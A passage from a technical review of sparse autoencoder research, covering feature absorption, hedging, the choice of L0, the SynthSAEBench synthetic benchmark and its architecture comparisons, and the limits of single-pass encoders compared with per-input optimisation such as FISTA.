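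The common feature also appears far more often during training. A batch of 4,096 inputs contains it about 205 times, while the rare feature appears about once every 24 batches. Between appearances of the rare feature, a latent that is starting to learn it gets updates only from inputs that wrongly activate the latent.

Those mistakes are common in a crowded space. With interference from 20 other features and a threshold of 1, a latent reading along a planted feature's direction fires falsely on about 1.3% of inputs. The common feature gets roughly two correct firings for every false one, while the rare feature gets about 2,500 false firings for every correct one. Raising the threshold to 2 still leaves about 30 false firings per correct one, and the latent then misses 99% of the feature's appearances. Even an atom that starts in exactly the right direction would therefore get nearly all its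 updates from mixtures of other features, and little would keep it there.

The recovery principle of Peng and colleagues predicts that autoencoders with too few atoms will favor common features, but the autoencoders in this experiment had an atom for every planted feature. With the right codes, the complete true dictionary would reconstruct every activation perfectly, so squared error alone doesn't require an autoencoder to leave out rare features. But learning a rare feature reduces the average squared error very little, and the single encoder pass makes rare features hard to detect.

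A sparsity penalty doesn't much change the balance between rare and common features. A latent for a rare feature reduces error only a little, but if it fires only when it should, it also adds little to the penalty, because both amounts are proportional to the feature's frequency. However, the dictionary has a limited number of places, and a second latent for a common feature can easily be worth more than one for a rare feature.

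The frequency bias also helps explain how a dictionary with 9% of the features can account for 71% of the variance. It finds the features that appear most often, which make up much more than 9% of what it has to reconstruct. The equal-rate result is more troubling because three architectures failed even though no feature was rare.

### How unusual the setting is

Few other controlled experiments have as many features per dimension as this one. The table compares the number of planted features per dimension with the number active at once per 100 dimensions.

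| Data | Planted features per dimension | Active features per 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, 2022 | 2 | 2 |
| Song and colleagues | 2 | 38 |
| Choi and colleagues | 4 to 16 | 8 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 21 | 4 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 32 | 20 |

Korznikov and colleagues' data have many features per dimension and many features active at once, both of which make recovery harder. By the counting rule, the data have only half the dimensions needed to recover the codes. Song and colleagues' data have more active features relative to the number of dimensions, but only 16 features in total. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data have almost as many features per dimension as Korznikov and colleagues' data, but far fewer are active at once.

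The paper argues that adding correlations between features is unlikely to help, since current architectures already fail on simpler, independent features. But the 100-dimensional data is easy only in that its features are independent, and one of those architectures, TopK, handled the equal-rate version almost perfectly.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication or a detailed reply. Shi and colleagues' survey cites the paper for its partly random autoencoders. Choi and colleagues come closest to a replication, since they also plant random, independent features with log-normal strengths, but in 768 dimensions. They found that most architectures recovered the features well when there were fewer of them and their frequencies weren't too uneven. They explain the conflicting results in earlier papers by arguing that recovery depends strongly on the data, but say it is unclear which setting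 best resembles a real model.

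## Why correlated and nested features are learned wrongly

Most of the planted features so far switched on independently, or nearly so, but features in text don't. Some are nested, such as "the word 'short'" within "words starting with S", and others are correlated, such as CSS and web pages. When planted features are nested or correlated, the planted dictionary often doesn't have the lowest training loss, and more data or better optimisation won't fix this mismatch.

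### Absorption

A child feature is active only when its parent feature is active. Suppose their directions, p for the parent and c for the child, are perpendicular, and both features have strength 1 when active. The parent is active alone on 20% of inputs, both are active on 10%, and neither is active on the rest. If the atoms are the planted features, the expected L0 is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4.

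An autoencoder can reconstruct the same data with fewer active latents. It keeps p as one atom but replaces c with (p + c)/√2, the direction halfway between them, and computes

f₁ = ReLU(p·x − c·x)

f₂ = √2 ReLU(c·x)

When the parent is active alone, f₁ is 1 and f₂ is 0. When both are active, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is √2, which gives exactly p + c. Reconstruction is perfect in both cases, but the expected L0 falls to 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The expected L1 norm also falls, from 0.4 to 0.34.

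Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this error feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They planted four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained an autoencoder with four latents and an L1 penalty. It recovered all four features when they were independent. When one feature (the child) could fire only alongside another (the parent), the child's latent absorbed the parent's direction, but the autoencoder still learned the other two features perfectly. A related post, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, reports that when parent and child are both active, the parent's latent is at 0 and the child's is at 1.42, almost exactly √2.

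Gradient descent can move from the planted dictionary to the absorbed one with the loss falling at every step, so training can end up there even without an unlucky start. If the child's atom tilts slightly towards p, the encoder can lower the parent's coefficient on shared inputs to match. Reconstruction stays perfect and the L1 penalty falls a little. Each further tilt lowers the penalty again.

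*C²R* (2026) includes a lemma that both L1 penalties and TopK strictly favour absorption when reconstruction is equally good. This claim seems too strong for TopK. With k = 1, the planted atoms in the example leave an average squared error of 0.1 and the absorbed ones leave none. With k = 2, both dictionaries reconstruct everything, so TopK's loss is the same for both.

Absorption is often incomplete when the parent's strength varies or the child sometimes appears without it. The absorbed atom contains parent and child in a fixed ratio, so it can't match changes in their relative strength. When the parent's strength varied slightly in the post's experiment, the parent's latent started firing weakly again to make up the difference. It fired at 0.20 when the parent's strength was 1, at 0.10 when it was 0.9, and not at all at 0.75. In another version, the child appeared without its parent 5%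 of the time. With a weak L1 penalty, the parent's latent fell to 0.61 on an input containing both features, and with a penalty four times as strong, it stopped firing on that input.

In language models, Chanin and colleagues used a linear classifier for a word's first letter in place of a planted feature. One latent in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word fires instead. The "short" latent's atom has about a fifth of the main latent's cosine with the classifier's direction, but the latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S". When they removed the component along the classifier's direction, the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

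"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language-model autoencoder it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser autoencoders. Its count leaves out partial absorption, so the true rate is probably higher.

Dorrell's optimality conditions rule out nested features in the best L1 dictionary, which explains why absorption is stable. Absorption replaces "dog" and "labrador" with "dog other than a labrador" and "labrador", which never fire together. Dorrell checked about 3,700 latents from an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 Small and found no pair that broke the conditions. This could be because training removes nesting, or because GPT-2 had no nested features to begin with.

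### Hedging

The absorption example had enough latents for every feature. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies autoencoders with too few. Its simplest case has a single latent and two perpendicular features, d₁ and d₂, both with strength 1. Ideally the latent would represent d₁ and ignore d₂.

Squared error rewards something else. Suppose the latent has the value 1 whenever d₁ is active and 0 otherwise. With no latent for d₂, the best the autoencoder can do along that direction is to output an average. When d₁ is absent, the average is P(d₂ | no d₁), and the decoder bias can supply it. When d₁ is present, the average is P(d₂ | d₁), and the atom has to supply the difference. Before rescaling to length 1, the best atom is therefore

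w = d₁ + [P(d₂ | d₁) − P(d₂ | no d₁)] d₂

The bracket is zero only when the features are independent. The table compares this formula with what the trained autoencoders learned.

| Relation of d₂ to d₁ | P(d₂ given d₁) | P(d₂ given no d₁) | Share of d₂ from the formula | What the autoencoder learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | None |
| Nested, d₂ only with d₁ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | About 0.25 |
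| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Some with a weak L1 penalty, none with a strong one |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | A negative amount |

In the independent case, the learned bias contained 0.2 of d₂, as the formula predicts. In the nested case, the autoencoder mixed in slightly more d₂ than predicted, probably because the latent also reads along d₂, so it fires more strongly when the child feature is present. Allowing for this in a version without biases gives 0.24.

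A stronger L1 penalty helps only when the features are positively correlated and d₂ sometimes appears alone. In that case, a latent that reads along d₂ also fires on inputs where d₂ appears alone, which adds to the penalty. A stronger penalty doesn't help with nested features, because the child never appears without its parent, or with negatively correlated features, because a negative component along d₂ doesn't cause extra firing. Giving the autoencoder a second latent fixed both the positively and the negatively correlated cases. In the nested case, a second latent would lead to absorption instead.

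Autoencoders for language models probably all have fewer latents than the model has features. To look for hedging in these autoencoders, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained one, continued training with and without them, and measured how far the old atoms had shifted along the new ones. They subtracted the shift along random directions as a baseline. On Gemma-2-2B, the shift was largest in narrow autoencoders, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It was still above the baseline at 65,536 latents.

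However, the baseline may be too low. Trained atoms and changes to the old atoms both tend to point where activations vary most, so they could overlap more than chance even without hedging. A single example is easier to interpret. When the group added one latent to an autoencoder, the new latent came to respond to CSS links in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use.

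Narrow autoencoders hedge more and wide ones absorb more, so the choice of width trades one error for the other. Making the dictionary very large doesn't solve this. Dorrell shows that with enough latents, an optimal L1 dictionary can give every data point its own atom because, as Till explained, a single combined atom has a lower penalty than two separate ones. Features therefore keep splitting as the dictionary grows, until each distinct direction in the data has an atom.

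### Too few or too many active latents

An autoencoder with a latent for every feature can also learn the features wrongly if too few latents are allowed to fire. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and an average of 11 active, and trained BatchTopK autoencoders at different values of L0.

- At an L0 of 11, the autoencoder learned the features exactly.
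- At 5, every latent contained parts of other features, and the latents for common features were the worst.
- At 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct.

When L0 is too low, the wrong atoms can give a lower squared error than the correct ones. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73, while an autoencoder with the planted atoms and the same limit had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0, where the correct dictionary would look worse than a wrong one whenever L0 is below its true value.

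Suppose features i and j are both active, with strengths mᵢ and mⱼ, but the sparsity limit lets only the latent for i fire. Tilting its atom by a small amount ε towards j reduces the squared error on this input by about 2εmᵢmⱼ. On inputs where j is absent or has its own latent active, the tilt adds an error proportional to ε². For a small enough tilt, the reduction is larger than the added error, so the planted dictionary isn't even a local minimum. In a test with five features, two of them active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an autoencoder at the planted dictionary with an L0 of 1.8 instead of 2. Training moved it away, which is consistent with this calculation.

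The calculation predicts a positive mixture whenever two features are sometimes active together and the limit cuts one off, but in the experiments, uncorrelated features didn't mix and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. The paper says its proof covers the negative case, but this looks like a mistake, because mᵢmⱼ is positive whatever the correlation. Biases, which the proof leaves out, more likely explain the mismatch. As with hedging, a trained bias can supply a missing feature's average, which leaves only the correlated part for the atoms to represent.

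Setting L0 too low is also hard to undo. The autoencoder still learned the correct features when L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 during training, but when L0 started at 2 and rose to 11, many atoms were still wrong at the end.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the atoms alone. Their diagnostic is the average absolute cosine over all pairs of atoms. If many atoms contain part of the same feature, they point in more similar directions and the average rises. On the 50-feature data, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed at roughly 11 when they squeezed the features into 40 dimensions, which made the features overlap. With only 25 latents, the minimum moved to 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features were active on average. JumpReLU autoencoders needed little tuning on these data, since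 their L0 settled near 11 over a wide range of penalty strengths.

On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the diagnostic rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. A few latents detected known concepts best at around the same L0. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so the paper concludes that most are too sparse.

That conclusion needs some caution because the diagnostic was nearly flat over a wide range on one layer, so it's better at ruling out L0 values that are much too low than at finding the best one. It also assumes that the true features are close to perpendicular. If a model stores related concepts in similar directions, its true dictionary might not have the lowest average cosine. The first-letter latents in the absorption study were most accurate at an L0 of roughly 25 to 100, depending on the layer. That study covered one narrow task and different autoencoders, but it suggests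 that the best L0 may vary between concepts.

### Which errors remain with unlimited data

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (2026) examines which errors the loss rewards even with unlimited data and no limits from the encoder or optimiser. It considers how much of the unexplained activation in each direction lies above the sparsity threshold. Merging, where one atom represents several features, and splitting, where several atoms represent one, are static properties of this loss. They can follow directly from how the planted features combine, regardless of what the autoencoder has learned.

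Absorption depends on the order in which atoms are learned, because each atom changes what is left for the others to explain. In the earlier parent and child example, suppose latents fire only on readings above 0.8. If the autoencoder learns p first, subtracting it from the shared inputs leaves c, so the next atom learns c and completes the planted dictionary. If it first learns the direction halfway between p and c, that atom explains the shared inputs completely. That atom reads only 0.71 when the parent is alone, so it stays off and the next atom learns p, which gives the absorbed dictionary. The paper explains differences between random seeds in the same way.

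Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, gives a formula for when one kind of merging pays. Suppose k related features are active together, and each consists of a shared parent direction plus a perpendicular part of its own, with length α. Separate atoms reconstruct the input exactly but use k latents, at a cost of λk if the loss charges λ per active latent. A single parent atom costs λ but misses the k individual parts, an error of kα². Merging is cheaper when

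λ > α²k/(k − 1)

At α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two active features and falls towards 0.25 as the number of active features grows. If only one is active, merging never helps. Zhang also calls this absorption, but here the child features lose their own atoms, whereas in the earlier example the parent's latent fails to fire on some inputs where the parent is present.

Training doesn't always find the solution with the lowest loss. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 runs on planted data in which the predicted merging never happened, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. But the autoencoders didn't recover the features either. At the best of five penalty strengths tested in one setting, only 23 of 256 planted features had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Because the runs ended so far from any clean solution, they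 are weak evidence about which solution has the lowest loss, but they do show that a correct theory of the loss can fail to predict what an autoencoder learns.

*On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that, under its conditions, the lowest-loss solutions recover the true features, and absorption appears only in higher-loss solutions where training gets stuck. This result can't extend to strictly nested features under an L1 or L0 penalty, because the absorbed dictionary in the example reconstructs the activations perfectly with a lower penalty than the planted one.

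The paper on event regimes also argues that an autoencoder can find a feature's direction without finding when it fires, and the reverse. Absorption can cause both failures at once. The parent's atom is exactly right, but its latent misses a third of the inputs that contain the parent. The child's latent fires on exactly the right inputs, but its atom is 45 degrees from the child's direction. According to the paper, the two kinds of recovery coincide only under special conditions, such as when a single feature dominates each event. Even then, a single ReLU can't express every firing pattern, so the encoder may add its own errors.

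### Proposed remedies

Using the same weights for the encoder and decoder can prevent absorption. In the absorbed solution, the parent latent's encoder direction is p − c but its decoder atom is p, and tied weights rule out this mismatch. In the post's toy experiments, tied autoencoders recovered the true features both when the features did not overlap and when ten features shared nine dimensions. Another post, *Broken Latents*, suggests that this works because a tied autoencoder can reduce interference only by making its atoms as perpendicular as possible.

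In the ten-feature test, tying the weights also made the reconstruction imperfect, and the post didn't try the method on a language model. Tied weights probably won't help with hedging, because hedging changes the encoder and the decoder in the same way.

*C²R* instead adds a training term that compares inputs in the same batch, to encourage each latent to represent a whole feature. The idea is sensible because absorption reduces the number of latents active on a single input, but it can be detected only by comparing inputs, since the parent's latent fires on some inputs that contain the parent feature and not on others.

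Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption by making the first part of the dictionary reconstruct inputs on its own, but that part is in effect a narrow autoencoder, so it hedges. Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent's encoder direction, while absorption subtracts some. Chanin and colleagues therefore tried to make the two effects cancel by giving the first part's reconstruction less weight in the loss. With one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect dictionary, although training had started from the correct dictionary.

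On Gemma-2-2B, multiplying the weight by about 0.75 at each step inwards through five nested levels produced an autoencoder that did better than both a standard and an ordinary Matryoshka autoencoder at detecting concepts with single latents, at avoiding feature splitting and on one test of whether latents separate concepts. Higher weights did better on a second test, which should measure much the same thing as the first, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why.

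A single weight can't suit every feature. When the three child features had firing probabilities of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5, the best weight found still left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common.

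## A benchmark with 16,384 correlated and hierarchical features

The experiments on absorption and hedging mostly studied one difficulty at a time, with a handful of planted features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to combine the difficulties on a larger scale. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and nesting among the features and a wide range of firing frequencies. The generative model is public and fixed, so different groups can test their autoencoders on the same data.

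### Generating an activation

The planted directions start out random, and an optimiser then moves them slightly apart. Each activation takes six steps.

1. Draw a normal random number gᵢ for every feature. The numbers are slightly correlated, because each is partly a weighted sum of 25 random numbers that all the features share.
2. Switch feature i on if gᵢ is above a threshold, set so that this happens with probability pᵢ. For a probability of 5%, the threshold is 1.645. Features whose numbers tend to rise together also tend to come on together.
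3. Give each active feature a normally distributed strength, cut off at zero as in the simpler recipe. The average is 5 for the most common feature and falls steadily to 4 for the rarest.
4. Apply the hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 form 128 trees, where every feature has four children, down to three levels below the root. Switch off any child whose parent is off. If several children of one parent are on, keep one at random and switch off the rest.
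5. Multiply each remaining child's strength by its parent's strength, divided by the parent's average strength.
6. Add up the active features and a constant bias.

The probabilities follow a version of Zipf's law, which also roughly describes word frequencies in text. They fall from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest. Step 4 makes nested features rarer than intended, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso correct for this approximately in advance. They divide a child's probability by its parent's, then increase it to allow for competition from siblings. The finished data have an L0 of 34.

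The correlations from the first step are weak. With the published settings, the numbers for two features typically have a correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative. Two features that are each on for 5% of inputs would then be on together about a fifth more or less often than by chance. So most of the dependence between features comes from the trees. Step 5 also makes the trees a demanding test, because the ratio of a child's strength to its parent's varies only with the child's own draw, and a nearly fixed ratio lets a single atom absorb both features.

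### Two more architectures

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training autoencoders with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because autoencoders for language models probably always have fewer latents than the models have features. The 4,096 most common features include every feature in the top three levels of the trees and 1,408 features from the bottom level. They account for about 25 of the 34 features active on an average input.

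The group trained five architectures on 200 million activations each. Three were BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty. The fourth was a Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, whose loss is

L = Σₘ (‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λSₘ) + αL_aux

where the sum runs over several sizes m, and x̂ₘ = f₁w₁ + … + fₘwₘ + β is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. Sₘ is a sparsity penalty on those latents, and L_aux is an extra term that revives dead latents. In this test m was 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096. The autoencoder used BatchTopK's activation rule, so Sₘ was zero.

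The first 128 latents contribute to all four reconstructions, and one reconstruction uses only those latents. This pushes common, general features to the front of the dictionary and reduces absorption. The sizes suit these data unusually well because the trees have exactly 128 roots. That may give the Matryoshka autoencoder an advantage it wouldn't have on a language model, where nobody knows the right sizes.

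The fifth architecture uses matching pursuit, an older method that picks latents one at a time. It has no encoder weights. It starts with the whole activation as the residual, r₀ = x, and repeats two steps k times:

l = the latent with the largest reading wₗ · rₜ

rₜ₊₁ = rₜ − (wₗ · rₜ)wₗ

The reading becomes the latent's coefficient, and if the method picks the same latent again, it adds the new reading to that coefficient. Training minimises the squared length of the final residual.

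Picking latents in sequence can remove interference. In the earlier example, a strong feature d₃ falsely activated the latent for d₁. Matching pursuit would pick d₃ first and subtract it, leaving nothing to trigger that latent. But this version always takes k steps, even when nothing worth explaining remains.

### Good reconstruction and good recovery come apart

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each architecture at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each. The table gives their average scores at an L0 of 25, which is about the true L0 if only the 4,096 most common features count. Dictionary recovery uses one-to-one matching.

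| Architecture | Explained variance | Dictionary recovery | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.879 |
| BatchTopK | 0.792 | 0.757 | 0.732 |
| JumpReLU | 0.795 | 0.753 | 0.732 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.835 | 0.693 | 0.446 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.765 | 0.604 | 0.556 |

Matryoshka was best at both finding the features and detecting them, although it reconstructed the activations worse than every other architecture except L1. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but the worst F1, and about 17% of its latents were redundant, meaning they shared their closest feature with another latent. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were almost tied. Results varied very little between seeds, so random starting weights don't explain the ranking.

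An average input contains about nine features outside the 4,096 most common. By a rough estimate, a dictionary with exactly the right atoms and codes for the common features would therefore explain about 77% of the variance. Matryoshka comes close to that, so calling its reconstruction poor is a little unfair. Matching pursuit explains 84%, so it must be using its atoms to approximate features they don't represent.

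### Choosing L0 means choosing between two kinds of error

At a higher L0, each latent fires more often. It misses fewer appearances of its feature, which raises recall, but it also responds to more interference, which lowers precision. If a feature is present on 1% of inputs and its latent fires on 2%, precision can't be above 50%. All the architectures showed some version of this trade-off.

Some architectures detect features better at an L0 below the true one. BatchTopK's F1 was 0.82 at an L0 of 20 and 0.73 at 25, and JumpReLU's scores were nearly the same. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to absorption, which lets the autoencoder describe an input with fewer active latents than the input has features. Matryoshka's F1 rose slightly, from 0.86 at 20 to 0.88 at 25. Its lead in detection is about 0.15 at an L0 of 25 but 0.06 if each architecture is scored at the better of its two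 L0s, which is a fairer comparison because users can choose the L0.

Matryoshka also lost its lead in dictionary recovery at an L0 of 20, where it scored 0.746 against BatchTopK's 0.753. At low L0, many of its latents were nearly dead, firing too rarely to be useful. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that training settled in a poor local minimum. Giving each level of the dictionary its own term for reviving dead latents reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

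The best L0 for recovering feature directions can differ from the best L0 for F1. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 autoencoders on the benchmark and found that dictionary recovery stayed high at high L0, while F1 for most architectures fell once L0 rose above a clear optimum.

### Supervised probes do better

None of the five architectures came close to a perfect F1. To find out how much better a detector could do, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most common features. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples, in this case activations marked with whether the feature was present. The probes had an average F1 of 0.974, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968. (Their accuracy was 99.98%, but that says little, because a probe that never fires is also right nearly all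 the time about a rare feature.)

It isn't surprising that the probes won, since they had the correct labels and each one's threshold was tuned to maximise F1. Their success still matters because a probe works in the same way as a JumpReLU latent, by reading along one direction and comparing the result with a threshold. A single linear pass is therefore enough to detect these features almost perfectly, and the autoencoders' errors must come mostly from what they learned in training.

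Later work supports this. In a 2026 post, *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin describes leaving Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 agent to improve the benchmark scores. With occasional hints, it raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and dictionary recovery from 0.78 to 0.84, still using 4,096 latents. Its changes included starting training with a higher k and gradually lowering it, sorting the Matryoshka latents by how often they fired, and adding one correction step to the encoder. Using more than three correction steps improved reconstruction but made the latents track the planted features less well, much as matching pursuit had.

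The agent optimised against the known features of a single data set, and Chanin suspects it partly overfitted to them. Results on language models were mixed, and the correction step seemed to fail at the setting that had worked best on the benchmark. Still, the new scores show that the gap in F1 wasn't an inherent limit of autoencoders on these data.

### What happens when features overlap more

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256, keeping the same number of features and an L0 of 25. By a rough estimate, this raises the cosine similarity between a typical feature and its nearest neighbour from 0.11 to 0.26. As the overlap grew, explained variance fell for every architecture except matching pursuit. Matching pursuit's explained variance rose, even though its dictionary recovery and F1 fell.

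The researchers conclude that matching pursuit uses chance overlaps to reconstruct activations without learning the features. This is plausible because even random atoms can explain much of the variance when there are many more atoms than dimensions. I roughly estimate that 25 steps of matching pursuit with 4,096 random atoms would explain about 20% of an activation's squared length in 1,536 dimensions and around 70% in 256.

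Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, later repeated the test with slightly different data, in which a child feature's strength didn't depend on its parent's. Going from 768 to 256 dimensions lowered matching pursuit's dictionary recovery only from 0.71 to 0.68, while BatchTopK fell from 0.73 to 0.49 and Matryoshka from 0.76 to 0.51. The L1 autoencoder fell only from 0.60 to 0.58. Matching pursuit therefore went from fourth of the five architectures to first. It may well fit noise when features overlap heavily, but the overlap reduced dictionary recovery much more for BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU.

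### Changing the other assumptions

Nobody knows how correlated or hierarchical a language model's features are, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied these settings too. Matryoshka SAEs generally remained best at finding and detecting features, and matching pursuit SAEs remained best at reconstruction.

- Stronger correlations raised explained variance for most architectures and slightly lowered F1, as the work on hedging would predict. The effect on dictionary recovery was unclear.
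- Changing how many shared random numbers produce the correlations, from 1 to 100, made almost no difference.
- Lowering all the firing probabilities, and the autoencoders' L0 to match, left the pattern broadly the same.
- Deeper trees, with two children per feature and six levels below the root, didn't change it either. These data still had 128 roots, so they don't test whether Matryoshka depends on having the right size for its first level.

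The clearest exception came from varying how much each feature's strength changes between inputs. In the standard data, a feature with an average strength of 5 typically has a standard deviation of about 0.5. Raising the standard deviation to as much as 10 improved dictionary recovery for every architecture, presumably because very strong appearances make a feature's direction stand out. It also lowered F1 for every architecture, because weak appearances are hard to tell from interference.

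Part of the fall in F1 was unavoidable. Feature strengths have an average of 4 or 5 and a standard deviation of 10, so about a third are negative and are set to zero. The benchmark still counts these features as active, although they add nothing to the activation, so even a perfect detector would miss them.

With highly variable strengths, the plain L1 autoencoder had the best dictionary recovery, although it came last on the standard data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why. The result isn't absurd, because the L1 penalty's best-known fault is that it shrinks coefficients, which needn't affect the atoms' directions. It also fits what Choi and colleagues found on data with log-normal strengths, where a ReLU autoencoder kept recovering the directions in settings where TopK collapsed. An architecture's ranking can evidently depend on how much feature strengths vary, and the standard benchmark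 covers only one case, with rather mild variation.

### Is the autoencoder the bottleneck?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that autoencoders fall short even on data where every feature is a linear direction by construction. They conclude that the bottleneck is the architectures and their training, not the assumption that features are linear, which is often blamed when autoencoders perform poorly on language models.

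The first half of this conclusion is well supported, but the second half goes too far, because a failure on linear data can't show that a language model's features are linear. Both problems could exist at once, and an autoencoder that solved the benchmark could still fail on a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that some concepts may not be linear directions, that their correlations and trees are simplified, and that they don't know how to set the number of features or the amount of overlap realistically. They also warn that real networks may have properties that nobody has thought to include.

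An autoencoder with 4,096 latents can't represent all 16,384 features, so imperfect recovery was guaranteed. Dictionary recovery counts only matched pairs, so the missing features lower the score only indirectly, through hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this limitation and regard it as the problem to solve, since autoencoders for language models face it too.

Chanin later measured how much the narrow width matters by training 4,096 atoms with the true codes supplied, so that the encoder made no mistakes. In the comments on the post about Claude, he reports that dictionary recovery reached only about 0.87. Matryoshka's 0.79 therefore looks better than it first appears, since more than half of its shortfall from a perfect score would remain even with a perfect encoder. He doubts that 4,096 latents can do better without a new kind of reconstruction loss. This supports blaming the method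 rather than the data, but the training objective is as much at fault as the architecture.

Vafaii and colleagues tested the objection more directly by training autoencoders with 16,384 latents, one for every feature. These scores average over all the features, including the rarest, so they aren't directly comparable with the scores at the narrower width.

| Architecture | Dictionary recovery, standard training | Dead latents | Dictionary recovery, retuned training |
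|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | 0.81 | Almost none | Not tested |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.65 | 1% | Not tested |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 31% | 0.84 |
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 10% | 0.81 |
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 49% | 0.86 |

Having enough latents was not sufficient for good recovery. With the standard settings, many latents never fired, and matching pursuit, which had almost no dead latents, easily beat the other architectures. Retuning the sparsity and learning rate, and adding ways to keep latents active, raised the other three to about matching pursuit's level or higher. Vafaii and colleagues' iterative method scored higher still, at 0.90. The original ranking therefore holds for narrow autoencoders with particular training settings, and is weaker evidence about the architectures in general.

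It is also uncertain how well the ranking carries over to language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that Matryoshka shows a similar pattern there. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for autoencoders trained on language models, found that Matryoshka did slightly worse on the usual proxy measures but much better at separating concepts. However, Chanin's later audit found two of the suite's concept-separation tests unreliable. On one, a perfect autoencoder built from the planted features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

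The audit found that tests that detect known concepts with a few latents are more trustworthy, and Matryoshka and BatchTopK perform similarly on them. Vafaii and colleagues trained both on Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 latents. The best single latent detected concepts with an accuracy of 0.768 for Matryoshka and 0.767 for BatchTopK. Such tests can miss real differences. On planted data, nearly all of Chanin's autoencoders scored above 0.99 on one version of the test, although their dictionary recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Still, there is little sign so far of the large lead in detection that Matryoshka has on the benchmark at an L0 of 25.

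## Replacing the encoder with optimisation for each input

A method can solve for the best code for each input, given the activation and the dictionary, instead of predicting the code in a single encoder pass. This takes much more computing time, but it gives better codes when the dictionary is right. In the broadest test so far, it also led to far better dictionaries.

### What a single pass can't compute

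In the earlier example, three feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with non-negative strengths and at most two features active. Every activation has only one such code, so exact recovery is possible. Suppose latent 1 reads the activation with weights v. To return the strength of feature 1 whenever feature 2 is also active, v must satisfy v·d₁ = 1 and v·d₂ = 0. To do the same when feature 3 is active, v must also satisfy v·d₃ = 0. The three directions sum to zero, so the three products must too. But these conditions make them sum to 1, so no weights can satisfy all three.

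O'Neill and colleagues prove a general version. Exact codes for N features require N independent readings, but a linear layer that receives M numbers can produce at most M independent readings. So if there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active together, a linear layer followed by a simple nonlinearity must make some errors, even when the data determine the codes. The amortisation gap is the difference between its codes and the best possible ones. Switching between the usual activation rules doesn't help, because ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU don't change the readings they keep.

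The theorem proves that the gap exists but doesn't give its size. In Choi and colleagues' main synthetic data, about 60 of 3,072 features are active in 768 dimensions, with strengths around 1. If an encoder projects the input onto the true atoms, interference has a standard deviation of about 0.3, so by a rough estimate 140 absent features score above 0.5 on a typical input. A threshold of 1 removes nearly all of these false positives, but also about half of the active features.

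Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, calculates how many dimensions a one-step readout needs. A guarantee for every combination of k features requires a number of dimensions that grows roughly with k². For a typical combination, a number proportional to k times the logarithm of the dictionary size is enough. The counting rule for solvers grows in the same way, but with a much smaller constant. For 60 active features out of 3,072, with strengths up to 1, a one-step readout needs about 5,300 dimensions under Vompa's formula to keep every reading within 0.5 of the truth with 90% probability. A solver needs about 470 under the counting rule.

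### How FISTA finds a code

Most of the work on replacing the encoder uses FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, which Beck and Teboulle published in 2009. For a fixed dictionary, it looks for the non-negative code f that minimises

½‖x − β − Wf‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

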